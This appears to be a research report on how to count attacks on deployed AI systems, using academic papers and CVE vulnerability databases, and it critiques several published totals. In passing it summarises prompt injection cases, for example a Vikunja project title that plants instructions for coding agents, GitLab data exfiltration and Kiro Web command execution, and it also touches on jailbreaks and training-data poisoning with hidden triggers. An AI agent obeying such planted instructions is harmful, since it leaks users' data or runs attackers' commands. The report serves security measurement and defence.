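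The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If a stricter reading of "deployed" ruled out six of the 24 papers, the yearly estimate would fall to 175. The estimate counts papers, not techniques. If the 24 papers contained 30 new techniques, the estimate would be about 292 techniques a year.

The coders would have to read roughly 800 of the 2,806 papers to reduce the margin to about a fifth of the estimate in either direction. Checking novelty would probably take the longest, because the coders must compare each candidate with all earlier work, including papers outside the sample.

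### Newer topics that the classifier may miss

The classifier learned its word weights from older papers, many of them about images. Adversa found that 65% of papers on attacking machine learning focused on vision. Papers on attacking AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks for a user, contain different words, such as "tools", "memory", "skills" and "web pages".

Several agent attacks in the August 2026 list score just above the 40% cut-off. LoginTrap, which targets agents that browse the web, scores 45%. ContextLeak, which uses malicious tools to steal what an agent has in its working context, scores 43%, and ECLIPSE, a prompt injection attack on agents that carry out long tasks, scores 41%. Some agent attacks score much higher, such as one on the memory of the agent OpenClaw, at 79%. But with this many so close to the cut-off, the list probably misses others that score just below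 it. The AUC of 0.998 would not reflect such misses, because the relevant papers in that test came from Carlini's older list.

A blind spot like this can hide growth in the number of attacks. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of image attacks but only half of agent attacks. In the first year researchers publish 90 image attacks and 10 agent attacks, and the classifier finds 86 of the 100. In the second year they publish 60 of each, and it finds 84 of the 120. The count falls slightly even though the true total rises by 20%.

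Replacing the word weights with a language model may help, but it can cause a similar problem. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini to extract attacks from papers on large language models. An expert checked 13 of the papers and found that Gemini had extracted 76 of the 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, as new attacks are almost by definition. Gemini missed them even though some papers described them as fully as famous attacks in the same paragraph.

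Coders should also sample papers that score below the cut-off. Waseda does not list papers that score under 40%, so coders would have to train their own classifier on Carlini's entries. Suppose they find 5,000 papers that score between 10% and 39%, read 500 at random and accept five. That 1% rate would add an estimated 50 papers to the count, with a 95% interval of 21 to 116. Coders should also draw a separate sample using search terms for new topics, such as "agent" and "tool", and retrain the classifier if it gives those papers low scores.

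### Few papers test deployed systems

Removing defences and stray papers still leaves many attacks that nobody has tried on a real product. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88, 72% focused on attacks, but only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems. That is about 18 papers in three years, some of which may be about defences, so at most about six a year from these conferences could enter a count of attacks on deployed systems.

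Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers study sophisticated mathematical attacks while criminals use simple tricks. The cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier come from their study. They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because victims may not report attacks and, as the team acknowledges, it is extremely difficult to prove whether a phishing page came from guesswork or calculation.

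Facebook's spam defences show why a laboratory result may not carry over to a product. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before the model that examines content becomes the main obstacle. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which check stopped them. Fooling a copy of the content model in a paper therefore doesn't demonstrate an attack on Facebook.

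*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a 2023 paper in which a nurse or doctor hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. The attacker needs inside knowledge of the model and of the hospital's access logs. Even in the version where the attacker knows only 30% of the logs, they must know about 24,700 access requests a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 a week. The comparison is rough because one patient visit can involve more than one request, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. The attack in the 2023 paper may well be new, but it would fail the codebook's "deployed" test.

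Some research does meet the standard. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a team that made real self-driving cars stop for "phantom" human figures with no depth. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes attacking a malware detector in live use by changing just a few bytes of a file. The paper urges researchers to look for real systems first and then develop attacks that cause a specific harm, instead of attacking a model and then imagining uses for the attack.

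More recent work on AI agents has a similar gap. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews 34 studies related to agents that search the web in many steps and write reports. Of these, 56% used simulated or offline document collections and 32% used the real web. None of the nine studies that dealt with deep research systems themselves tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product. The 32% is not directly comparable with the 20% that Apruzzese and colleagues found, because researchers can run an experimental agent on the real web without attacking anyone's product.

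An attack is not new just because a paper tests it on a live product. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), which covers the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build, takes its jailbreak and prompt injection methods from earlier papers. Successful tests of such methods increase a count of findings but not a count of techniques.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection papers by year

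Two publications from 2026 give yearly figures for related topics. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) searched five databases for work on automated red teaming, which uses software to attack a system to test it. Iyer and colleagues analysed papers on language model security, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, from a database kept by Promptfoo, and recorded the attacks that each paper presented as its own. The table shows yearly totals of their half-yearly figures.

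| Year | Red-teaming publications | Papers with language model attacks | Attacks presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 376 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2023 | 569 | 45 | 79 |
| 2024 | 2,043 | 194 | 243 |
| 2025 | 1,352 | 365 | 494 |
| 2026 (part) | Not covered | 259 | 357 |

From 2024 to 2025, red-teaming publications fell by 34% while papers with language model attacks rose by 88%. The review reports substantial growth in red-teaming publications, which is true for 2022 to 2025 as a whole but not for the final year. A keyword count cannot show whether red-teaming research really declined, whether databases had not finished indexing 2025 papers at the time of the search, or whether researchers had started using other terms.

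The figures from Iyer and colleagues come closer to a count of attacks, but the rise in attacks depends on how Promptfoo collects papers, and Promptfoo does not publish its criteria. New attacks per paper hardly changed, at about 1.3 in 2024 and 1.4 in 2025, so most of the rise came from an increase in papers. When Iyer and colleagues checked Promptfoo's database against an independent survey, it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers that should have been in scope, so the database could grow quickly just by becoming more thorough.

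Iyer and colleagues label their 2026 figures as the first half of the year, but they accessed the database on 10 April, so the figures cover about 100 days. Scaling them up to a full year would be risky, because the number of papers may rise and fall with conference deadlines.

The series also excludes attacks on training data and can include attacks that were not tested on a deployed product. Its count of 494 attacks for 2025 is therefore not an estimate of new attacks on deployed systems, even for language models.

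### Variants published as new methods

Researchers have reasons to present small changes as new attacks. Zhang notes that an attack paper can count as a contribution if it applies a known technique to a new target, and that every newly released model is another target. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, finds that one major family of attacks consists mostly of image attacks adapted with rules that keep the altered data feasible. Under the codebook, a change of data type alone does not make a technique new.

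Counting is also harder because papers use different names for the same attack. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. Across their whole collection of papers, they reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 groups by merging duplicate names. Of these groups, 1,133 kept a verified claim to be new. The team calls this number an upper bound because a false claim can go unnoticed if no other paper contradicts it. They also sorted the groups into 401 broader categories, one of which, for altered images, contained 126 attacks.

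Counting papers can also understate the number of successful attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers rarely consider breaking one defence a contribution, so they publish papers that break many at once. A count of techniques would include only the new methods in such a paper, no matter how many defences those methods defeat.

When two papers overlap, coders should keep the earlier one. The study of customised GPTs kept the one with more citations, which is a sensible way to choose well-known attacks for testing. In a yearly count, however, that rule could assign an attack to a later year if a follow-up paper had more citations than the original.

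### Preprint and conference dates

The same paper can also appear under two different years. *The Promptware Kill Chain* cites a review of jailbreak guardrails as a 2025 preprint, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, cites it as a 2026 conference paper. Anyone who merges the two reference lists by title and year would count the review twice.

Matching by title alone would solve that case but not others. *SoK* records a preprint whose title changed between October 2025 and July 2026. Zhang removed duplicates by comparing titles after standardising capitals, punctuation and spaces, which would count the two versions as separate papers. The arXiv identifier stays the same when the title changes, so coders should match on the identifier first.

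*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review from another field, dates a formally published paper by when that version went online, and a preprint by when its first version appeared. This rule is reasonable for describing a literature, but it makes past years' totals unstable, because a preprint counted in 2025 moves to 2026 if a conference publishes it that year. Of the review's 178 papers, 47 were still preprints at the cut-off.

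The codebook avoids this problem by dating each attack from its earliest qualifying document. Waseda similarly groups papers by the month in their arXiv identifiers, which does not change when authors revise a paper. Coders still need to check the version history because authors sometimes add experiments later. If the first version tests only a laboratory model and a revision six months later adds a commercial product, the attack qualifies from the date of the revision.

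## Counting AI-related records in vulnerability databases

Every CVE record names at least one product, whereas a research paper can describe an attack without naming any, so the CVE list is a natural place to count flaws in deployed AI systems. But a record doesn't normally state whether the product contains a machine learning model. People who count AI records have to find them by searching for keywords, listing AI products, relying on flaw-type labels or asking a language model to read the descriptions.

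### Searching for keywords

The simplest method is to search the descriptions for terms such as "AI", "LLM" (large language model) or "prompt injection". This can find AI flaws in products that nobody would think to check. In November 2026, for example, the security company VulnCheck published a CVE record about the link between Vikunja, an open-source to-do list, and coding agents. Anyone with permission to edit a project could write instructions into its title, and the agent would treat them as authoritative. The record's description contains the words "prompt injection", so a keyword search would find it.

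Keyword searches also return products unrelated to machine learning. One of the 13 entries on Jordan's list for 2025 is ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting fan speeds and processor settings on ASUS motherboards. Jordan describes it as an AI support tool, probably because of its name.

Girnus and colleagues' count for TrendAI has a similar oddity. It lists 102 records as being about servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Of these, 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024, so the other seven must date from 2018 to 2023, before Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Those seven are probably about something else with the same initials, though the published figures may contain a mistake.

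Relevant records that a search misses are harder to spot than irrelevant ones it returns. A record for a graphics driver may describe a memory error without mentioning AI, so a search for "AI" will miss it even if the driver runs in thousands of data centres. Adding the vendor's name to the search finds those records, but it also returns records of flaws that matter only on gaming PCs.

### Listing AI products

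Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, selects records by product instead. It tracks more than 1,250 CVE records for AI tools from 50 vendors. Readers can easily check a product list, and a flaw in a listed tool is counted even if its description doesn't mention AI. But the list needs updating with every product launch, and it would almost certainly miss Vikunja.

The total can change substantially depending on which products are counted. Expel gives figures for ten tools, which together have 770 records, or about 60% of the total. The tool with the most records is n8n, with 161. Companies use it to automate workflows, with or without an AI model, so a stricter list might exclude it. That would reduce the total by 13%.

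Records can also end up under the wrong product. One of Expel's three main entries for LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, is about malicious code in Trivy, a general-purpose security scanner, and the fixes listed are versions of Trivy. Some of Expel's figures are also inconsistent. The summary table lists 82 records for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, but the text below it gives 55.

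### CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection

Most CWE labels don't identify AI records, because an AI product can have the same cross-site scripting flaw as any website. CWE-1427 is an exception because it covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's text from the developer's instructions.

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, in June 2024, for version 4.16 of the CWE list. Older records would have the label only if someone went back and added it, so a yearly count based on CWE-1427 would start near zero even if prompt injection was already common.

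In early December 2026, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 records under "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", a label for prompt injection. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* found about 670 attacks on AI in an earlier period. Not all of those were prompt injection, but the label probably misses most of the cases that were.

Two of the ten records at the top of CIRCL's list appear to have nothing to do with language models, so they probably don't belong among the 32. One describes a flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business servers, that could let a user run their own code with administrator rights. The other describes a flaw in an installer for Johnson Controls building-control software that could let an attacker make the installer load the wrong file. Flaws like these normally belong under CWE-427, which covers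 programs that look for files in unsafe places, so someone may have picked 1427 instead of 427 by mistake.

Ten records, two of them with errors, are too few to estimate the error rate reliably. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%, and the ten were not a random sample. But with only 32 records in total, a few errors would noticeably change the results.

Which records get the label also depends on how a few CNAs apply it. VulnCheck published four of the ten records and Amazon published two. VulnCheck uses CWE-1427 for two flaws that it calls indirect prompt injection, but a CNA that read its mapping notes more strictly would not have given them that label.

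Many records have no usable label for the type of flaw. According to Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026), flaws of undetermined type have been the largest group in AI software in every quarter since the start of 2025. Some other common labels, such as CWE-284 for access control, are so broad that the CWE's editors advise against using them.

A program could fill in missing labels, but it would probably do worst on the rare ones. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) trained a small language model on 234,770 CVE descriptions. The model assigned the right label to 87.4% of 27,780 test records, but its macro F1 was only 60.7%. A label's F1 score combines the share of records with that label that the model finds and the share of its predictions of that label that are right. Macro F1 averages the scores for all 205 labels in the test,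 so a label with ten records counts as much as one with thousands.

If 30 of the test records were prompt injection and the model missed every one, its accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model can identify prompt injection, the one label that an AI count needs. Mosievskiy also tested the model only on records where the NVD's label and an AI-generated label agreed, and disputed records are likely to be harder to classify.

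### Classifying records with language models

A language model can judge a description by its meaning, so it should be able to tell that an "agent" in a backup program is not an AI agent. Girnus and colleagues first pick out candidates with a keyword filter, then have a language model check each one and give a confidence score. This takes much less computation than having a model read the whole database, but it misses any AI-related record that the filter left out.

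*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025, uses one AI agent to propose a label for a CVE record and another to criticise the label. The possible labels are non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, the study's term for attacks on the AI itself. The system then matches the adversarial records to categories in NIST's taxonomy.

Some records fit two of those labels. In November 2026 Amazon published one about Kiro Web, an online coding tool. An attacker could plant text that ran commands in the user's development environment when the agent repeated it to the user. The attack worked with agents running certain models. Amazon gave the record both CWE-1427 and the older label for command injection. Ordinary software failed to clean up the text, but the attack also needs the model to repeat it, so two reasonable people could label this record differently.

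Short descriptions cause other mistakes. The description in the Johnson Controls record repeats the name of the wrong label and mentions "LLM prompting", so a language model that read only the description would probably flag the record as AI-related. The AISec study recommends writing more detailed descriptions and using classifiers that also read the full advisory and other linked pages.

### The published totals side by side

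Two of the most recent totals are in Wallarm's *API ThreatStats Report 2026* (2026), which updates the company's earlier count, and Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026), which gives a figure for a single quarter.

| Source | Period | How it selects records | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues (TrendAI) | 2018 to 2025 | Keyword filter, then a language model | Graphics hardware and drivers, frameworks, model servers, language model tools, agents | 6,086, with 1,583 in 2024 and 2,130 in 2025 |
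| *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* | 2021 to part of 2025 | AI agents that propose and criticise labels | Supply chain flaws and attacks on the AI itself | 1.57% of about 128,000 (around 2,010), with 0.52% (around 670) adversarial |
| Wallarm, 2025 report | 2024 | Starts from records about APIs | AI-related flaws, nearly all involving APIs | 439 |
| Wallarm, 2026 report | 2025 | Starts from 67,058 security bulletins of all kinds | AI-related flaws, 36% involving APIs | 2,185 |
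| Jordan (Fluency) | 2024 and part of 2025 | Search of the NVD | Only prompt injection in 2024, several kinds of flaw in 2025 | 4 in 2024, 13 in part of 2025 |
| Kaspersky | April to June 2026 | Its own database, which combines three others | Language models, AI tools and plugins | 935 |
| Expel | All years up to 2026 | List of products from 50 vendors | Any CVE record for a listed product | Over 1,250 |

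Several of these totals can't go on the same chart. Expel's is a running total that includes records from 2023, and Kaspersky's covers three months.

Even a single publisher's figures can mix periods. Girnus and colleagues count 6,086 AI records from 2018 to 2025, which is 2.7% of the 224,808 records in their yearly totals for that period. But they describe finding the 6,086 in an analysis of 330,239 records, which would make the share 1.8%. Because 330,239 is more than the yearly totals add up to, it must be the size of the whole database, including records from other years.

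### Graphics hardware in TrendAI's total

The largest group in TrendAI's count is GPU and AI hardware, with 3,127 records, or 51.4%. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that train and run most large AI models, and this group includes Nvidia's drivers and the software for programming its chips. Nvidia's drivers are also used for computer games, so a flaw that lets one user of a shared computer take it over through the graphics driver counts as an AI vulnerability here, even if the computer has never run an AI model.

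Girnus and colleagues don't give yearly totals for this group, but we can estimate them from their forecast. They expect 1,000 to 1,300 GPU and hardware records in 2026, 10% to 43% more than in 2025, which implies about 909 in 2025. They also report that the group grew by 21.6% in 2025, so it had about 750 records in 2024. Without these records, TrendAI's totals would be roughly 835 for 2024 and 1,220 for 2025.

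Language model tools had 756 records in 2025, fewer than graphics hardware. This also contradicts one of the report's main conclusions, that flaws in these tools now dominate.

One record can belong to several of the eight groups, so adding up the groups gives 8,204, which is 35% more than the actual number of records, 6,086. Girnus and colleagues rate 1,593 records as high or critical severity, which is 26.2% of all the AI records but 48.9% of the 3,257 that have a severity score. One of their summary points wrongly gives 26.2% as the share of scored records.

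### Why the AISec study finds a smaller share

TrendAI's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 give 5,513 AI records out of 167,160, or 3.3%. The AISec study's 1.57% is less than half that share.

Part of the gap comes from timing. TrendAI's totals imply that the number of CVE records added since the start of 2021 reached 128,000 in about March 2025, so the AISec study seems to have missed most of 2025, when AI records were unusually common. Stopping TrendAI's count at the same point would lower its share to roughly 3.0%, assuming records appeared evenly through 2025.

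Graphics hardware could account for the rest. TrendAI has only 2,959 records outside that group for all eight years. Even if all of them dated from 2021 to 2025, they would make up just 1.8% of the records from those years. The two classifiers may therefore agree fairly well about everything except drivers. But they could reach similar shares by flagging different records, and only a comparison of the two lists would show whether they did.

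The 0.52% is the figure to use for AI-specific attacks, though it is a share of records, not of new techniques. The study found that such disclosures increased from 2024 onward.

### How Wallarm's count changed

Wallarm seems to have drawn its 2024 total of AI-related records from a collection of API flaws. CyberSecurity News' *2025 API Threats Report* describes how the company collected CVE records and bug bounty disclosures about APIs and sorted them by flaw type. If the AI records came from that collection, nearly all of them were bound to involve APIs, and Wallarm's figure of 98.9% could not show that AI flaws are mostly API flaws.

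For 2025, Wallarm began with 67,058 security bulletins, which it describes as nearly all of the year's published vulnerabilities. It found 2,185 AI-related flaws, 786 of which involved APIs. Wallarm's *AI Is the New Risk Multiplier* (2026) compares the 2,185 directly with an earlier count of 439 and reports a 398% increase. But the number of AI flaws that did not involve APIs rose from about 5 to 1,399, which is much more likely to be the result of a wider search than of a sudden change in AI software.

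The quarterly figures for 2025 also suggest that the definition changed. TechNadu's *Wallarm Q2 2025 Report* gives 19 AI-specific API flaws for the first quarter and 34 for the second, and Wallarm (2025) also gives the 34. The total for the half year is therefore 53, compared with 786 for the full year. There is a similar gap in the totals for API flaws of all kinds. Wallarm counted 639 in the second quarter, 9.8% more than in the first, which makes about 1,220 for the half year, while its annual report gives 11,053.

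Wallarm's totals have moved closer to TrendAI's as a result. In January 2025, Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025) covered Wallarm's 439 records for 2024. A 1,025% rise to that total implies about 39 records in 2023. TrendAI's count is about 18 times Wallarm's for 2023 and 3.6 times Wallarm's for 2024. For 2025, TrendAI's count of 2,130 is slightly lower than Wallarm's 2,185.

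The near-match between Wallarm's and TrendAI's totals for 2025 is partly a coincidence. Wallarm found 315 flaws related to MCP that year, while TrendAI found 95. The companies must disagree about many other records too, because the 220 extra MCP flaws would otherwise have made Wallarm's total much higher.

### Why Fluency's totals are so small

All four records on Jordan's list for 2024 involve prompt injection. For example, PandasAI lets people ask questions about tables of data in plain English, and a carefully worded question could make it run an attacker's code. A count this narrow is reasonable if the aim is to find AI-specific attacks. But it is hard to believe there were only four in 2024, since the AISec study found hundreds over a period slightly longer than 2021 to 2024.

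The 2025 list follows a looser rule. Only three of its 13 entries involve prompt injection, and the others include a way to break out of an Nvidia software container and a cross-site scripting flaw in a WordPress chatbot plugin. Expel's tables alone contain five similar flaws with 2024 identifiers, in Flowise, Gradio (two), Ollama and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Including them would raise Jordan's 2024 total from 4 to 9.

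Jordan's figures for 2025 are also slightly inconsistent. The list has 13 rows but 14 records, because one row contains two CVE identifiers. The table of flaw types also totals 14, but only because it counts a flaw in the Cursor code editor twice and leaves out one of the Nvidia records.

Because the rule changed between the two years, Jordan's totals cannot show how fast attacks on AI are growing.

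### Kaspersky's three databases

The 935 flaws Kaspersky counted for the second quarter of 2026 come from the CVE list, GitHub's security advisories and the BDU, a Russian vulnerability database. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q1 2026* (2026) used only the CVE list for its general vulnerability statistics. Kaspersky warns that its figures for earlier periods may differ from those in previous reports, so quarterly figures are more comparable when they all come from the same edition.

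Kaspersky doesn't explain how it merges the three databases, so the total of 935 may include duplicates as well as flaws that have no CVE record.

Kaspersky says its count covers language models, AI tools and plugins, and does not mention hardware. It reports ten times as many flaws in the second quarter as in the fourth quarter of 2025, which implies about 94 in the earlier quarter. TrendAI counted an average of about 530 a quarter in 2025, so Kaspersky's definition must have been much narrower.

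OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent, had more than 200 CVE records in that quarter alone. If Kaspersky counted all of them, they made up over a fifth of its total of 935. Expel tracks only about 100 OpenClaw records in total, and notes that others exist.

The flaws vary widely in severity, but each adds one to the total. In OpenClaw, a single malicious link could make the program send its login token to an attacker, who might then take control of the agent. In Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, people who were only allowed to read a channel could pin messages in it. Both flaws are ordinary access and validation mistakes that don't depend on how a model behaves.

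### Correcting a total for classifier errors

A classifier miscounts AI-related records because it flags some records that aren't about AI and misses some that are. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-related records that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other records that it leaves out. If we know both, we can estimate the true number of AI-related records.

Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity that flags 2,130 of 48,164 records, the same number that TrendAI found for 2025. If T is the true number of AI records, the classifier correctly flags 0.90 × T of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining records:

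0.90 × T + 0.01 × (48,164 − T) = 2,130

Solving this gives a T of about 1,850. Around 460 of the flags are false, and the classifier has missed about 185 true records. The general formula, where N is the number of records, is:

T = [flagged − N × (1 − specificity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Small changes in specificity move the result a long way.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | False flags | Missed records | Estimated true number |
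|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 463 | 185 | 1,852 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 230 | 211 | 2,111 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 46 | 232 | 2,316 |
| 70% | 99% | 458 | 717 | 2,389 |

The same 2,130 flags could therefore mean that there are 280 fewer AI records than reported, or 260 more.

TrendAI's early figures suggest which rows are realistic. In 2018 it flagged 178 of 18,672 records, or 0.95%. A classifier with 99% specificity would be expected to flag about 187 by mistake even if none of the records involved AI. TrendAI's specificity was therefore probably above 99% in 2018, but it may have been lower in 2025, when many more ordinary products had "AI" in their descriptions.

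Rare categories need even better classifiers. The AISec study labelled about 670 of 128,000 records as adversarial. A classifier with 99.5% specificity would wrongly flag about 640 records, nearly as many as the study labelled adversarial. Keeping false flags below 10% of the 670 would require a specificity of about 99.95%.

None of the five companies gives an error rate with its total. Girnus and colleagues mention confidence scores, but a wrong answer can still get a high score. The abstract of *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* gives the study's shares without a margin of error. Mosievskiy publishes test results, but they are for a program that assigns CWE labels, not for a count of AI records.

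A publisher could estimate the classifier's errors in a few days by checking records by hand. Suppose someone reads 200 of the 2,130 flagged records and finds that 156, or 78%, are actually about AI. That suggests about 1,661 of the flagged records are. The same person then reads 1,000 of the 46,034 unflagged records and finds four about AI that the classifier missed, which suggests it missed about 184 in total. Adding the two gives an estimate of 1,845 AI-related records.

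The estimate for missed records is the weaker part. Four in 1,000 has a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 0.16% to 1.0%, so the classifier could have missed from 70 to 470 records. Reading more unflagged records at random would narrow this range slowly. It would be quicker to sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among records from companies that sell AI products, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

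### What selective enrichment does to the counts

NVD's *Vulnerability Status* explains that enrichment adds CWE labels and product lists to a record, so searches that rely on either often use the NVD's version. Since April 2026, however, NIST has enriched only some records.

eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists two priority groups besides flaws that attackers are known to have exploited: flaws that affect US federal systems, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical. Flaws in a small open-source AI agent are less likely to fall into either group than flaws in an operating system or a web browser. The policy could therefore remove a larger share of AI records than of other records from label-based counts.

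*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) covers the 13,441 records published between 15 April and 15 June 2026. NIST left 5,099 (38%) of them unscheduled. By 15 June it had analysed 6,759, about half, and given product names to 6,755. Bos writes for a company that offers its own enrichment service and has an interest in making the gap look serious, but anyone can check these figures against the NVD's public data.

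CNAs can add their own labels, so a record can have one even if NIST doesn't add it. Amazon and VulnCheck, for example, supplied CWE-1427 for the records on CIRCL's page. But a count that combines labels from CNAs and NIST will still change when NIST labels fewer records.

In a hypothetical example, CNAs publish 100 prompt injection records in 2025 and 150 in 2026, and they label 40% of them correctly in both years. NIST correctly labels 90% of the rest in 2025 but only half in 2026. A search by label would find 94 records in 2025 and 105 in 2026, an increase of 12%, although the actual number of prompt injection records rose by 50%.

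The change affects earlier years too. NIST has had a backlog since early 2024, and it moved every backlogged record from before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" group. It may return to some, but many gaps from 2024 and 2025 will probably remain. NIST also stopped routinely re-analysing records that change after enrichment, so if a CNA later adds an AI product to an old record, the NVD's product list may not show it.

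A count that uses only the labels from CNAs would avoid the break in April 2026, because the same rule would apply before and after that date. The count would be lower and would include mistakes like those in the IBM and Johnson Controls records. Publishing it next to the combined count would show how much of any change came from NIST.

NIST accepts requests by email to enrich particular records. Someone who requested enrichment for all the missing AI records would get a more complete list, but would also raise the AI share of all enriched records, because nobody would be making the same effort for other products.

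## Finding attacks that never receive a CVE

Even a perfect search of the CVE list would miss many attacks on deployed AI systems, because nobody files a record for them. The flaw may lie in how the model behaves, with no faulty code to identify. The vendor may run the product on its own servers and fix the flaw without announcing it, or rule the problem out of scope. Some reports stay private. Counting attacks without a CVE requires searching vendors' advisories, researchers' posts, bounty programmes and databases of AI flaws.

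### Similar attacks, different records

GitLab is a platform where companies store and review code, and many run it on their own servers. A flaw in GitLab let an attacker use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue (a discussion of a bug or task). The flaw has a CVE record, which links to a report on the bounty platform HackerOne and carries the CWE label for prompt injection. Customers can fix it by installing a newer version.

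*No CVE, no problem*, by Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, describes seven issues in ChatGPT that might also leak personal data. Keller writes that such cases typically get no CVE identifier because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a specific defect that someone can patch. But the GitLab attack also relied on a model's behaviour. The more important difference is probably that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so customers have no version to update.

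AI tools that people install do get CVE records. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists several for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, including one for a data theft flaw that users can fix by updating to version 2.0.65.

### Can a model have a vulnerability?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. According to NVIDIA, flaws in models almost always fail both tests.

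Someone can copy a model's abilities by sending it thousands of questions and recording the answers. NVIDIA's reasoning is that the model worked as its developer intended, and the application around it failed to limit the questions. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to jailbreaks, adversarial examples and attacks that reveal training data. If code hidden in a model file runs when a program loads the file, the flaw is in the program or the file format.

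The company compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The database works correctly when it runs those commands, and the flaw is in the website that passed them on.

The comparison is weaker for prompt injection. A website can send its command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text never runs as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the user's text together, so the application can limit the damage from an attack but cannot fully clean the input. If there is no secure way to use a model, the CVE rule on shared functions would in effect treat the model as the flawed product.

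NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, which is a model whose training data an attacker has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden trigger. Companies can check whether they have downloaded that specific model file. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where data and models come from.

Testing whether a problem is specific to one model makes sense for deciding what to patch, but it works badly for counting discoveries. Under this test, an attack that works on every model would add nothing to the CVE total, even if it were the most important attack of the year.

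Other researchers have considered how to record more AI vulnerabilities. In 2021, Jonathan Spring and colleagues published a thought experiment about what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI needs its own kind of security reporting, partly because attacks often work on many models. NVIDIA gives this as one of its reasons for not assigning identifiers. Fazelnia and colleagues propose a separate database, supported by a structured list of what each model contains. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours building new AI vulnerability standards into established frameworks such as the CVE Program.

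A separate database would make AI-specific attacks easier to count, but security teams would have to check two lists, and flaws like GitLab's could appear in both. Either option also requires clearly distinguishing an attack from the flaw behind it. According to CWE, this was still difficult for common AI attacks as of version 4.20 of its list.

### The CVE Program's draft playbook

The CVE Program's AI working group grew out of informal meetings, and in August 2024 the CVE Program (2024) asked for a charter to present to its Board. That December, a Board member warned that if the program did not set limits, outside organisations might shape which AI flaws get identifiers. The group then asked its members which specific cases deserved a CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) call the results "surprisingly mixed".

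The group published a blog post on 18 February 2025, but the CVE Board heard that it had drawn very little feedback. Work on a playbook followed, and the CVE Program (2025) planned to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal for tags to mark AI-related records. These tags would save people counting attacks much of the work of searching and classifying. By the summer, the first draft was not due until 7 July, and another working group had suggested informing users through better CWE guidance.

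The draft reached the CVE Board on 1 October 2025. It advises organisations that release products with AI features on when to assign a CVE identifier. It mainly covers deserialisation bugs, in which a program runs malicious code while loading a model file, and prompt injection. Board members discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

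It is unclear whether the playbook was published. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), from three weeks later, list no session on it, and the CVE Board minutes for November 2025 and January 2026 do not mention it. The program's AI forum in July 2026 dealt with flaws that AI discovers. The playbook could still have been published, because the CVE Board was having trouble getting updates from its working groups. Without published guidance, CNAs have to apply the general rules case by case.

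Keller reports that one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection should generally not receive a CVE if it only gets past a detection system, but can if it exposes personal data or hidden functions. By this standard, the GitLab attack qualifies and most jailbreaks do not. The seven ChatGPT issues might qualify too, but even with clearer guidance on eligibility, they would not be on the list unless OpenAI assigned them identifiers.

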